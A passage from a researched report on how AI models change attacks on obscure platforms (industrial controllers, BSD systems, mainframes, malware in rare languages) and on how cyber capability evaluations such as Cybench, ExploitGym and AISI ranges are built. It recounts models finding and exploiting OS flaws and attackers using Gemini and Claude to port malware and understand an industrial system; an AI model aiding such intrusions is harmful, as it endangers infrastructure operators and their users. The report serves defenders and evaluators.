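| Records recovered from the attackers | A model explaining the equipment or writing code they could not have written | Existing software and their own expertise |
| When they acquired the ability | Soon after more capable models appeared | Before those models existed |

By these standards, exposure and motive seem to explain the Iranian campaign. The group was experienced, the controllers were common and open, and its preparations go back to 2024. Monterrey is the strongest evidence that AI played a part, even though the attempt failed, because the recovered files show a model explaining an industrial system to people who apparently didn't understand it. The August advisory is stronger evidence than the Iranian campaign but weaker than Monterrey, because the agencies report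 that AI wrote the scripts but do not identify the attackers or publish any records.

Researchers could test the agencies' judgement more directly by giving two groups of programmers with no industrial training the same isolated controller, manuals and free software, and letting only one group use AI. Comparing how many in each group succeeded, and how quickly, would measure the reduction in expertise and time that the agencies call dramatic. Repeating the experiment with a rare controller would show whether AI helps more where expertise is scarce or with equipment that people have already written about.

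## Minority operating systems, mainframes and old business software

Operating systems with few users are easier to test than rare controllers, because anyone can install a copy and testers don't need to understand a physical plant. In April 2026 Anthropic published results for two of them, OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Both are free, Unix-like systems that companies run mostly on servers and network equipment, and OpenBSD is known mainly for its security.

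### Old flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that would let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and built a working exploit that gives an outsider full control of an affected server.

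The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen lesser findings as well as the 27-year-old flaw. If "several dozen" means 40, each finding cost about $500. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known which run would succeed, so $20,000 is a fairer measure of what the flaw cost to find. The FreeBSD search took several hours and covered hundreds of files.

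In both cases nobody helped the model after the first request. People had chosen the targets and built the software that ran the search. Professional reviewers check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to a program's maintainers. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of a sample of 198 reports.

AI models quickly came to need less help from specialists. An independent company showed that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance, and Forescout's researcher had to keep correcting that model. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

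Niels Provos, who has looked for security flaws for 30 years, wrote the OpenBSD code and added it to the system in November 1998. He recalled in an August 2026 article for APNIC that he had "reviewed the code, committed it, and forgotten about it". Other people also examined it, since OpenBSD's developers audit their code unusually thoroughly and other projects reuse it.

After Anthropic's announcement, Provos found the flaw again with three other models, including GLM 5.1, an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run. Such an audit costs between tens of dollars and the low hundreds. Provos concludes that finding flaws depends more on how people organise the search than on having the most advanced model, and that defenders should assume attackers can already do the same. The repeat was easier than the original because Provos knew that the code contained a flaw. Stronger evidence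 comes from a separate search, in which GLM 5.1 found flaws in a widely used software library without anyone steering it. Both results concern finding flaws, so they don't show that a cheaper model could have built the FreeBSD exploit.

### Attention was scarcer than information

Anyone could have read the OpenBSD and FreeBSD code at any time in those 27 and 17 years, but no expert had had the time and patience to read the right lines closely enough. Discussing FreeBSD, Carlini and colleagues say that a model can check every important file, including those that people skip because they assume somebody else has already looked.

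A critic of Anthropic gives a less flattering account that supports the same conclusion. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, FreeBSD's code shares an ancestor with a version that MIT repaired in 2007, a year before FreeBSD adopted the unrepaired code, and Mythos merely retrieved the repair from its training data. Carlini and colleagues had reasoned that a model cannot have memorised a flaw nobody knew about. A published repair to a related program weakens that argument, but doesn't show that the model relied on the repair. If it did, the information needed to fix FreeBSD had been public for almost two decades, and no person had connected the two programs.

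These cases fit the earlier expectation that minority operating systems would lose their protection early. As with the old games, the model's guesses could be checked automatically. A real flaw of this kind crashes the program, so the model can discard wrong guesses without human help.

Carlini and colleagues expect the same to happen to other defences. They distinguish hard barriers from measures that only make an attack tedious, and think that those relying on "friction" may become much weaker against attackers with AI. Protection by obscurity is a form of friction. The OpenBSD flaw is not a typical example of what obscurity hides, because experts had examined the system closely even though it had few users. A minority system that nobody audits probably contains flaws that are easier to find.

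### Why banks and governments keep mainframes

Mainframes are large computers built to process huge numbers of transactions without stopping. They handle most of the world's financial transactions, as well as airline bookings and government records, according to the programme entry for security engineer Adam Toscher's OrangeCon talk, *Hacking Big Iron With AI* (2026). Rocket Software's *Mythos and the New Mainframe Security Conversation* states that 90% of the top 100 banks run on them. Rocket sells mainframe software, so it benefits from a high figure.

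IBM, which makes mainframes, says that customers keep them for their resilience, security and speed, and that translating a company's COBOL programs does not replace any of these. *The mainframe moment* (Miller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that moving off old systems also carries operational risks, even if AI makes the work much faster. IT Finanzmagazin's *Nicht der Mainframe ist das Risiko, sondern seine unkontrollierten Schnittstellen* (2026; roughly, "The mainframe isn't the risk, its uncontrolled interfaces are") argues that banning mainframes from critical uses may do more harm than good.

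The people who understand mainframes and old business software are leaving. Loynds (2026), in *This Dying Programming Language Powers Global Infrastructure*, reports that COBOL, which dates from 1960, still handles most cash-machine and card transactions while its engineers retire. In *The Dinosaur in the Room*, Bryan (2026), a mainframe security tester, describes the number of people able to secure mainframes as "shrinking" and complains that researchers publish few mainframe flaws. Neither source gives a headcount. Few published flaws could mean that the platform is well made or that hardly anyone has looked, and the OpenBSD case is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

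### What AI changes for an attacker on a mainframe

In *The bill for technical debt just came due* (2026), Mark Wilson, a mainframe specialist with more than 40 years' experience, calls obscurity the "comfort blanket" around old code. Owners reasoned that if nobody understood a program any more, nobody could attack it. Wilson writes that this was never really true "but it was true enough", and that Mythos removes that protection.

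The commenter Uwe Graf objected that Wilson had applied Anthropic's results to mainframes without concrete evidence. Graf argued that searching a widely used open-source project differs from assessing a bank's own application after 30 years of changes, with its own data formats, security rules and dependencies. Wilson agreed that open source is much easier for the tools to handle and acknowledged having glossed over the difference in the article. The remaining worry was about owners, whose program may have had a well-defined scope only in the mind of "someone who left in 1998".

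Graf's objection matters because a mainframe involves two kinds of obscurity. The platform has public manuals, so a model can explain it to a newcomer. Toscher's talk in June 2026, for an audience with no mainframe background, introduced an AI assistant that interprets a mainframe's display and advises a security tester where to look next. Toscher argues that testers misread these machines because they expect permissions to work as they do on modern systems, a misunderstanding a model can correct. But the planned demonstration used a much older operating system than the one banks run today. The skill shortage was also easing before generative AI. Philip Young has released tools since 2013 that let people with little mainframe knowledge test their own machines, according to Secretcon's *Phil Young*.

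The source code of the bank's own programs, however, is private, so an outsider would need to steal it or work from the compiled version. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, so Rocket Software's claim that the model cannot see inside compiled mainframe programs or vendors' closed software is doubtful as a general limit. But the researchers don't report trying it on mainframe software, which runs on a different kind of processor and has far fewer public examples for a model to learn from. GPT-4o's poor results in COBOL suggest that this could matter, though current models are much stronger.

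An attacker may not need to analyse the old code. Wilson thinks attacks on mainframes usually come through the platform's connections, such as a link from a web application or an account with more authority than it needs, and seldom target the platform directly. Toscher likewise says the most common findings in real tests are configuration mistakes. Whitbourne, writing for BMC, a software company that sells mainframe security products, makes a similar case in *Don't Let "Inherent Mainframe Security" Make You Complacent About Mythos*. An intruder who enters through a connected web server deals with common technology for most of the route, so obscurity protects only the last part.

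A successful attack on a mainframe is also worth more than one on a Mac or a cheap controller. Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful theft brings in $5 million, 1% of attempts succeed and each attempt costs $10,000. The attacker then makes an average of $40,000 per attempt, which covers a porting cost of $80,000 after two banks, or $23,000 after one. Well-funded criminals could therefore have afforded to learn the platform before AI. The recurring cost may be the larger obstacle, because stealing money requires knowing how each bank approves and reconciles payments, and that knowledge is of little use at the next bank.

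No AI-assisted attack on a mainframe appears to have been publicly reported as of early December 2026. The argument that AI endangers mainframes is based on specialists' reasoning and on results from other systems.

### What regulators said about old systems

Financial regulators still treated the new models as an urgent concern. Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*, reported in May that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks so that the banks could spend the time on risks that AI had exposed.

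The same month, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the FCA, said jointly with the Bank of England and the Treasury that current AI models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at lower cost. They told firms to account for their increased exposure from systems their makers no longer support. In June the ECB (2026) told a member of the European Parliament that the marginal cost of finding and exploiting flaws could fall. The ESRB, the EU board that monitors risks to the whole financial system, describes the change in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) as a lower "price of admission" for attackers. It adds that old systems are hard to secure because their designers often did not have security in mind.

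Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, gave the most concrete instructions. In her letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked the heads of the largest euro-area banks for action plans by 31 October. The longer-term measures include replacing old or unsupported technology, with extra controls where replacement isn't feasible. Systems exposed to the internet come first, which fits the mainframe specialists' view that the connections are the weak point.

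The letter does not mention mainframes or COBOL, and "legacy" is a loose word. A mainframe that IBM still maintains is a supported system, even if its programs are 50 years old. An abandoned web framework from 2010 is unsupported but may be familiar to attackers. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) warns about old systems because they are hard to maintain and owners postpone updates. These concerns would apply equally if every attacker already understood the technology.

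Bank executives' advisers addressed obscurity more directly. The Star's *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026) quotes TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, as saying that undiscovered flaws in old infrastructure "are now accessible". In ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, Nitin Seth of the consultancy Incedo says that the model breaks banks' assumption that flaws can stay hidden for long. Large US banks had by then tested Mythos on their own systems and were sharing what they learned with smaller banks that lacked access. If the large banks published how the model performed on mainframe code, the results could settle much of the argument between Wilson and Graf.

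### Macs and Linux desktops

On desktop systems, AI's effect is hard to separate from older causes. Attacks on Macs might increase because there are more Macs (n in the earlier formula), because their owners have more worth stealing (v), or because malware has become cheaper to develop (F). Each cause should produce a different pattern.

If market share is the cause, attacks should rise with sales, either gradually or with a jump at a threshold, as O'Donnell's model predicted. If value is the cause, attackers should concentrate on whatever has become profitable, such as business accounts or cryptocurrency, and Windows users with the same things to steal should also suffer more attacks. If cheaper development is the cause, there should be more separate malicious programs with fewer victims each, and attacks should spread to even smaller systems, such as Linux on home computers, whose users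 have not suddenly become more numerous or richer.

The best-known figures for Mac infections, from Flashback and from the cases Federighi described, can't distinguish these patterns. They give the sizes of particular outbreaks, not a yearly trend, and they predate the AI models that could have made a difference.

Even a yearly count would need careful interpretation, because security companies often count distinct malicious files, and an author can turn one program into thousands of slightly different files. AI makes these variants easier to produce, so the count could rise sharply while the number of infected Macs stayed the same. A better measure would be infections per thousand machines on each system, broken down by what the attackers stole.

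Linux is a minority system only on the desktop. It runs a large share of the world's servers and connected devices, so attackers have long had a reason to learn it, and a total for "Linux malware" is a poor measure of the risk to home users.

Linux may be harder to attack because it is common elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues ran several thousand scans of the Linux kernel with Mythos Preview, which found several flaws that an outsider could reach over a network. It could not turn any of them into a working exploit, which the team attributes to Linux's layers of protection. Its only successful Linux exploits required an ordinary account on the machine. On FreeBSD, it gained full control from outside. That one success is too little evidence to rank the two systems. But if widely used systems attract more work on their defences, a minority system may have fewer other protections once it loses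 its obscurity.

### From a flaw to a victim

Finding a flaw, building a working exploit and using it against a victim are separate steps, and many attempts fail between the first and the second. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds but took full control of only ten programs. But the second step is becoming easier. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit from a set of known Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

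In the third step, the attacker has to find a system that still has the flaw, avoid notice and gain something from the intrusion, all of which a laboratory test leaves out. FreeBSD issued its patch on 26 March, before Anthropic described the exploit, so an attacker would need a server whose owner had not installed it. Such a server may not be hard to find. The ESRB warns that attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes, and that AI is reducing the time this takes from weeks to hours.

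| System | Finding a flaw | Building a working exploit | Using it against a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | AI did this | A crash only, no control of the machine | No case reported |
| FreeBSD | AI did this | AI did this, with full control from outside | No case reported |
| Linux | AI did this | AI did this, but only for someone with an account on the machine | Attacks are common, but AI's part is unmeasured |
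| macOS | Anthropic reports flaws in "every major operating system" | Anthropic makes the same general claim | Attacks were serious before capable AI |
| Mainframes and COBOL | Human testers do this, and an AI assistant now exists | No AI-built exploit published | No AI-assisted case on public record |

The last column would be the slowest to fill even if attackers had already changed their habits, because a crashed server or a stolen file rarely shows whether a model helped the intruder. The files recovered after the Monterrey intrusion were an exception.

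## Malware written in rarely used languages

Obscurity can protect attackers too. Security products and analysts are best equipped to handle the languages that most malware authors use, so products may be slower to detect malware in a rare language, and analysts may be slower to understand it. An attacker who ports malware to a rare language for this reason may still target the same Windows users as before.

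AI should make it much easier to port malware to rarely used languages, because the work requires little except skill, and strong models can now learn to use even very obscure languages if they can run their own code.

Security products look for malware in two main ways. Static analysis examines a file before it runs, largely by comparing it with patterns from known malware. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does, such as copying saved passwords. Rewriting malware in another programming language changes the file greatly but preserves most of its behaviour, so it should affect static analysis far more than behavioural detection.

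Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit*, looked up 399,043 Windows files from a public malware collection and found that antivirus products generally detected those in less-used languages less often. This doesn't prove that the language was the cause, because programmers who learn a rare language may also be better at hiding malware in other ways. The researchers therefore wrote the same simple, well-known malicious programs in many languages without disguising them. They concluded that changing the language alone can drastically reduce detection. Their experiment covers only static analysis, and they point out that malware that passes it often still has to get past behavioural checks.

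Analysts also need longer to reverse-engineer such programs. Some languages add so much standard code that a program which only prints a greeting contains thousands of functions, and the analyst has to find the few that the programmer wrote.

### Rewrites before generative AI

For a long time, most malware authors had good reasons to stay with C and C++. Herzog (2019) explains in *Malware Against the C Monoculture* that C offered plenty of example code and leaked malware to copy, and that C programs ran without the victim having to install anything else. Newer languages had much less to copy, and Herzog called learning one a "costly, avoidable investment".

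Some state groups rewrote their malware despite the effort involved. APT28, which researchers link to Russian military intelligence, first wrote its Zebrocy malware in Delphi. A version largely in Go appeared in late 2018, with part of it copied word for word from free code, and the group rewrote one component in Nim in 2019. Another group, Telebots, rewrote a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access) from Python into Rust. Analysts also found Linux versions, and Herzog suggested that the group had wanted a language that made it easier to attack several operating systems. Groups may therefore rewrite malware for reasons other than evading detection.

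Criminals also began writing malware in less common languages. BlackBerry's *Old Dogs New Tricks* (2021) notes that malware authors have a reputation for being slow to change what works, but that ransoms worth millions of dollars had persuaded some groups to experiment. The ransomware gang Hive moved to Rust, and its rival BlackByte moved from C# to Go. Malware in Go increased by nearly 2,000% between 2017 and early 2021, according to the security company Intezer (cited in The Hacker News, 2021). The increase started from a low base, and BlackBerry found that Go, D, Nim and Rust together still accounted for only a small percentage of malware, as IT World Canada reported at the time.

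People rewrote malware in rarely used languages without modern language models, so an unusual language in a malware sample from 2026 is not evidence that AI was used. But each rewrite needed a programmer who knew the language or was willing to learn it.

Attackers began to use AI for some of this work soon afterwards. In January 2025 Google reported that Russian state groups had asked its model Gemini to help rewrite publicly available malware in another language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool*. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) listed rewriting code in different languages among attackers' uses of AI.

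### A new version every day

The most detailed public case is APT36, a group based in Pakistan that mainly spies on the Indian government. *APT36*, a March 2026 report by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues for the security company Bitdefender, describes how the group adopted AI and began producing a new malware variant every day. The report calls the result "vibeware", after "vibe coding", which means programming by telling an AI what you want. The researchers link the campaign to APT36 with medium confidence.

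The programs were written in Nim, Zig and Crystal, as well as the better-known Rust, Go and C#. Nim has a share of less than 0.1% in popularity rankings, so few programmers could have written code in it without help. The researchers found traces of AI-based code editors in the group's projects, and emojis in the programs' output messages.

The group had a backdoor in Crystal by late December 2025. Two samples of a nearly identical backdoor in Zig are dated 9 February 2026, and the researchers consider the Zig version a direct port. The gap is about six weeks, but the porting itself may have taken hours. Dates inside malware can also be false, and another program in the collection is dated 1981.

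Much of the code was bad. One program collected passwords from web browsers but could not send them anywhere because the destination address was still a placeholder. Another was supposed to report whether an infected computer was still online, but the check reset the computer's last active time, so the program always reported that it was online. A compiler accepts mistakes like these because it checks only whether the code follows the language's rules. Programs also tended to fail once their logic became moderately complicated.

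Bitdefender's researchers nevertheless thought the volume was dangerous. Most of the victims they identified had several of the programs at once, each written in a different language and communicating in its own way. If defenders removed one, the intruders could return through another. Schipor and colleagues call this a "Distributed Denial of Detection", meaning that the group tries to exhaust defenders with many programs instead of outwitting them.

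Producing many versions of a piece of malware helps a group most when each version's chance of escaping notice is independent of the others'. Suppose, with invented figures, that each version has a 5% chance and the group produces 30 in a month. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. But if the defender's product recognises something that all 30 versions do, such as reading saved passwords, it will probably catch either all of them or none, and the group's chance stays close to 5%. Each failure may also alert the defender to the rest of the campaign.

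Schipor and colleagues at Bitdefender write that niche languages make detection engines start again from scratch, but they also call the campaign a "technical regression" aimed at a kind of detection that modern products have long since replaced. These claims are compatible because the first applies to static analysis and the second to behavioural detection. An organisation that relies mainly on static analysis is still exposed. Bitdefender sells behavioural protection, so it benefits from this conclusion. It does not report how often the malware versions in each language evaded detection.

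APT36 did not fully trust its new programs. It kept its established tools as a backup, and people still carried out the break-ins by hand, making frequent typing errors. Other attackers had tried the same strategy with no reported help from AI. Apostolopoulos and colleagues mention a group called Tomiris that tried malware in one language after another until something ran on the victim's machine. AI makes this strategy practical for groups with fewer programmers.

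### What 12 alerts can show

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is more reassuring. The team collected 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way and searched for them in the records of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had appeared on customers' protected computers, and all 12 raised alerts. Most of the others were research demonstrations, files that companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached.

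Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it behaves when it runs, so existing products still catch it. Bitdefender's researchers say much the same about behavioural detection. The two companies disagree mainly about how much it matters if there is a lot more poor-quality malware.

Detecting 12 out of 12 samples does not rule out a high failure rate on other malware families. At least seven of the samples were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program in Rust, built within six days from the same code, so a product that recognises one will probably recognise them all. The 12 samples belong to only five families, and a product that missed 45% of such families would still catch all five about one time in 20.

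Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its records of customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025. They end months before the APT36 campaign and before the much stronger coding agents of 2026. The collection was also broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners whose only connection with AI was "ChatGPT" in the file name, so the 3% that reached customers is not the share of AI-written malware that attackers use.

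Another problem is that the team searched for exact copies of files, using a digital fingerprint that changes if even one character in a file changes. This works when an attacker sends the same file to many victims. It is weakest against the strategy that worries Bitdefender most, used in campaigns like APT36's, where a version may reach one office and never appear in any public collection. A search for known fingerprints would not find that version.

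The study also provides little evidence about rare languages. Rust is the only unusual one that Unit 42 mentions, and by 2025 analysts knew it much better than Nim or Crystal. Unit 42 tested whether AI's involvement helps malware escape detection, rather than whether an unfamiliar language does.

### Malware with no sign of AI

Both companies could count only malware that somebody had connected with AI. Microsoft lists signs of AI use such as emojis, chatty comments and long, redundant names. Careful programmers leave fewer of these signs, so the malware that researchers recognise as AI-written probably comes disproportionately from careless ones, which makes AI-written malware look worse than it is.

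VoidLink, a set of programs for controlling infected Linux computers, shows how much analysts can overestimate the work behind malware. It was well designed and had a core written in Zig, so its discoverers at first thought that a team had built it over many months. They also found a plan for three teams that covered more than 30 weeks. But the developer had left internal files exposed on a server, and Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reports that AI had written the plan and nearly all of the code, probably under one person's direction. By 4 December 2025, about a week after the earliest of these files, the project had more than 88,000 lines of code and a working program. When the researchers gave the recovered specifications to an AI coding assistant, it produced code with a similar structure.

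The project probably took longer than that week. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found victims from as early as September 2025 and thinks the attackers were using an earlier version then. Check Point Research believes the developer gave the AI some existing code to start from. Even so, Talos judged that a small team would have struggled to finish the work in the reported two months without AI.

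Nothing in the finished program had revealed the AI's role. If the developer had protected the server better, VoidLink would have been recorded as the work of a skilled team that wrote in Zig. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) therefore advises analysts to assume that AI may have helped with any malware they examine. This assumption is sensible in an investigation, but nobody knows how many other AI-assisted programs have been recorded as the work of skilled teams.

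### New languages, familiar targets

So far, the effect of easier code translation is clearer in the languages attackers use than in the targets they choose. APT36 tried several languages, but its main victims were still the Indian government and its embassies, with the Afghan government and some private businesses as secondary targets. VoidLink's known victims were mostly in technology, with some in finance. The attackers scanned whole blocks of addresses, so Talos thought they probably had no particular organisations in mind, though it could not rule out an authorised security exercise. Unit 42 found no concentration in any industry or region.

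Microsoft reports that people still decide whom to attack, even when AI writes the code. Criminals who gain a new ability from AI may use it on as many victims as possible. In May 2026 Google described the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The criminals behind it had planned a mass attack, as the earlier cost formula would predict for people who want money.

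Many of VoidLink's add-ons were for Linux desktops, which Talos considers unusual because so few people use them. This is one hint of the spread to smaller systems expected from cheaper development. But Talos describes break-ins to servers and no attacks on desktop users, so the add-ons show only what the developer prepared for.

Languages that work on several operating systems could also make it easier for attackers to change targets. APT36's backdoor written in Crystal, for example, could run on Windows, macOS and Linux. Yet attackers have had such languages for years without making full use of them. Herzog describes JRat, malware written mainly in Java, a portable language, whose developers still implemented more functions for Windows, the platform with the most users, than for other systems.

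AI may also affect rare systems that attackers did not choose as targets. Microsoft says that intruders use AI to interpret unfamiliar technologies and operating systems they find after breaking in. The intruders in Monterrey used Claude this way when it identified the industrial server. A count of the organisations that attackers meant to target would miss this effect.

Evidence about which language malware is written in is also much easier to collect than evidence about which platforms it targets. Analysts can usually identify the language from a single captured file, wherever it turns up. Somebody has to be watching a niche platform to notice that attackers have moved to it, and security companies get most of their data from ordinary office computers. A shift towards rare controllers or mainframes could be well under way before it appeared in records like Unit 42's.

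## Which targets dangerous-capability evaluations use

Tests of AI models could reveal a new ability to attack niche platforms before attackers use it, because evaluators can choose the target. But most published cyber tests target browsers, web applications, open-source programs and simulated company networks. One exception is Cooling Tower, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI is a government research organisation that tests new models, sometimes before their release.

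### Three kinds of test

The shortest tests are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. An evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, behind a flaw in a program or website, and the model has to exploit the flaw to read it. A computer can mark the answer because the text is either right or wrong. Cybench, a public set, contains 40 puzzles from past competitions. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), they cover cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering, exploitation and some miscellaneous problems.

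Scores depend on how evaluators count attempts. Meta gave its model ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each of the 40 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 10. AISI usually reports the average success rate over several runs. A model with a 10% chance of success on every attempt would score about 10% by AISI's method and about 65% by Meta's (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Meta's method suits a target that an attacker can try repeatedly, but it would exaggerate the danger to a controller that the attacker's first mistake might ruin.

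Cybench grades its puzzles by how quickly people solved them, and Meta warns that this does not always match what is difficult for AI. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that Meta tested for comparison, solved one of the eight hard puzzles and none of the 18 medium ones, though one success could be luck. The warning matters for niche platforms because most human competitors might fail a puzzle in a rare language they had never seen, while a strong agent with the manual and a compiler might solve it easily.

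AISI has its own suite of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, and it has timed experts on more than a third of them. It then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

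In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. By May the suite was too easy for the best models, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI says its estimates hold only for tasks similar to those in its suite. The sixteen-minute estimate for Sonnet 4.5 therefore doesn't apply to mainframes unless the suite contains mainframe tasks.

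Other tests use real software with a known flaw. The model gets the flawed version and has to make the program fail or build a working exploit. In CyberGym, agents reproduce known flaws in open-source projects. In ExploitGym, they have the harder job of turning an input that triggers a flaw into an exploit. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which involve ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Mythos Preview completed 157 tasks (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 completed 120 (about 13%). GPT-6 Astra later scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

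This method favours popular software because it needs published flaws. The flaws also have to be recent, since a model may have seen older ones and their exploits in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of this kind, but OpenAI was concerned about such contamination and built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published V8 flaws. Few niche platforms would have that many. Bryan, the mainframe tester, complained that researchers publish few mainframe flaws, and this shortage would make a mainframe version of ExploitBench hard to build.

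A cyber range is a simulated network in which an AI agent or a person can safely attempt a multi-step attack. Evaluators count the steps completed and the attempts that reach the end. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. A person would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

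Counting completed steps shows progress before any model can finish, but a model that gets stuck early never attempts the later steps. Meta avoided this problem when it tested models on ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. If a model failed an intermediate step, the evaluators gave it the correct result and let it try the next one. No model took over a machine, but the models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average.

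The score also depends on elicitation, which is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, including the tools, time and computing budget they give it. Meta gave its agents only two basic tools and acknowledges that this may underestimate them. It says that many real tasks need reverse-engineering software. An attacker studying an unfamiliar device would need such software more than most attackers. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range and found that models were still improving at that limit.

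### What the published tests cover

The table lists the main tests with public descriptions. A dash means that the test's summary does not give the information.

| Test | Target | Operating systems and languages | Industrial or legacy systems | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 competition puzzles | Vary by puzzle | No category for them | None |
| CyberGym | Known flaws in open-source projects | Vary by project | No category for them | None |
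| ExploitGym | Known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and an operating-system kernel | Linux for the kernel tasks | – | – |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Known flaws in V8, a well-protected browser and operating system, and private benchmarks | – | None mentioned | Built-in protections |
| Meta's private exploit tasks | 12 types of flawed program | – | – | – |
| AISI's short tasks | 95 self-contained problems | – | – | – |
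| CAIBench's ranges | Ten small environments, some with common web software | – | – | The AI plays the defender in some |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Small company network | – | None mentioned | None |
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Office network and industrial control system | – | Industrial | None |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Better-protected company network | – | None mentioned | Security controls, but nobody watching |

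Few of these summaries name an operating system and hardly any name a language, so it is difficult to check whether they cover niche platforms. OpenAI does not name the browser or operating system its experts used. Meta describes its private tasks by the skill they require, and AISI does the same for its 95 tasks. Any of the three could have included a niche platform without reporting it. Keeping tasks private has a legitimate purpose, because a published task may end up in the next model's training data, but outsiders can then confirm what a test covers only if the evaluator describes it.

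Anthropic names ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 among the cyber tests for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions before its current 5.2 models. The open-source crashes and Firefox exploits described earlier come from the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 tests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added CyScenarioBench and range testing by AISI. The four shared tests all use mainstream software or public open-source projects.

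Not all public projects are popular, so OSS-Fuzz and CyberGym may well include some that few people use. But the evaluators would report a single total that counts success on a little-known program the same as success on a famous one. Publishing separate results for the least-used projects would take almost no extra work and would show whether a model does worse on them.

### Why evaluators choose common targets

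An exploit for a popular browser might work on hundreds of millions of computers, whereas Censys found just over 10,000 exposed controllers from three major manufacturers. An evaluator with time for only one test could reasonably choose the browser for that reason. But the number of machines is an incomplete measure of harm, because a single controller may run a town's water plant.

Common tests also let evaluators compare models. Cybench has existed long enough for evaluators to run it on many models, so they can compare a new score with earlier ones. A new test on a rare controller would have no earlier scores. Siddik cautions that scores from different established tests are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in their tasks, the software around the model and what counts as success.

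A mainframe task would also lack a human baseline. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and those tasks require ordinary security skills. Timing people on a mainframe task would mean hiring mainframe specialists. The shortage of these specialists, which protected the platform, would also make it hard to judge the task's difficulty.

Ordinary software is also easy to copy. The ten ranges in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) run in Docker containers, packages of software that behave the same way on any suitable computer, so an evaluator can start a fresh copy for every attempt. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes work to automate the construction of larger ranges. Evaluators can't copy a physical controller this way, and Forescout's experiment showed that a model may destroy one. Ten attempts by each of five models could destroy up to 50 controllers. Evaluators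 can avoid this expense by using a simulator, but only if it behaves like the device.

These costs are a good reason to leave out industrial devices and mainframes, but not minority operating systems or rare languages. Anyone can install OpenBSD, and Sharma and colleagues needed only an interpreter for each of their four obscure languages. An evaluator could rewrite part of an existing puzzle set in a rare language for little more than the cost of checking the translation.

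A more pressing problem for evaluators in 2026 was that their tests kept becoming too easy for new models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was difficult enough to measure it. The research group Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare it with GPT-5.5, which hid a large difference between the two models in exploit development. ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed the difference with harder problems, but those problems are in software that experts know well, so they don't measure how well a model performs on software that few people know.

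### What happened on Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In early 2026, AISI tested seven models on it and on The Last Ones. The most recent of those models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on Cooling Tower.

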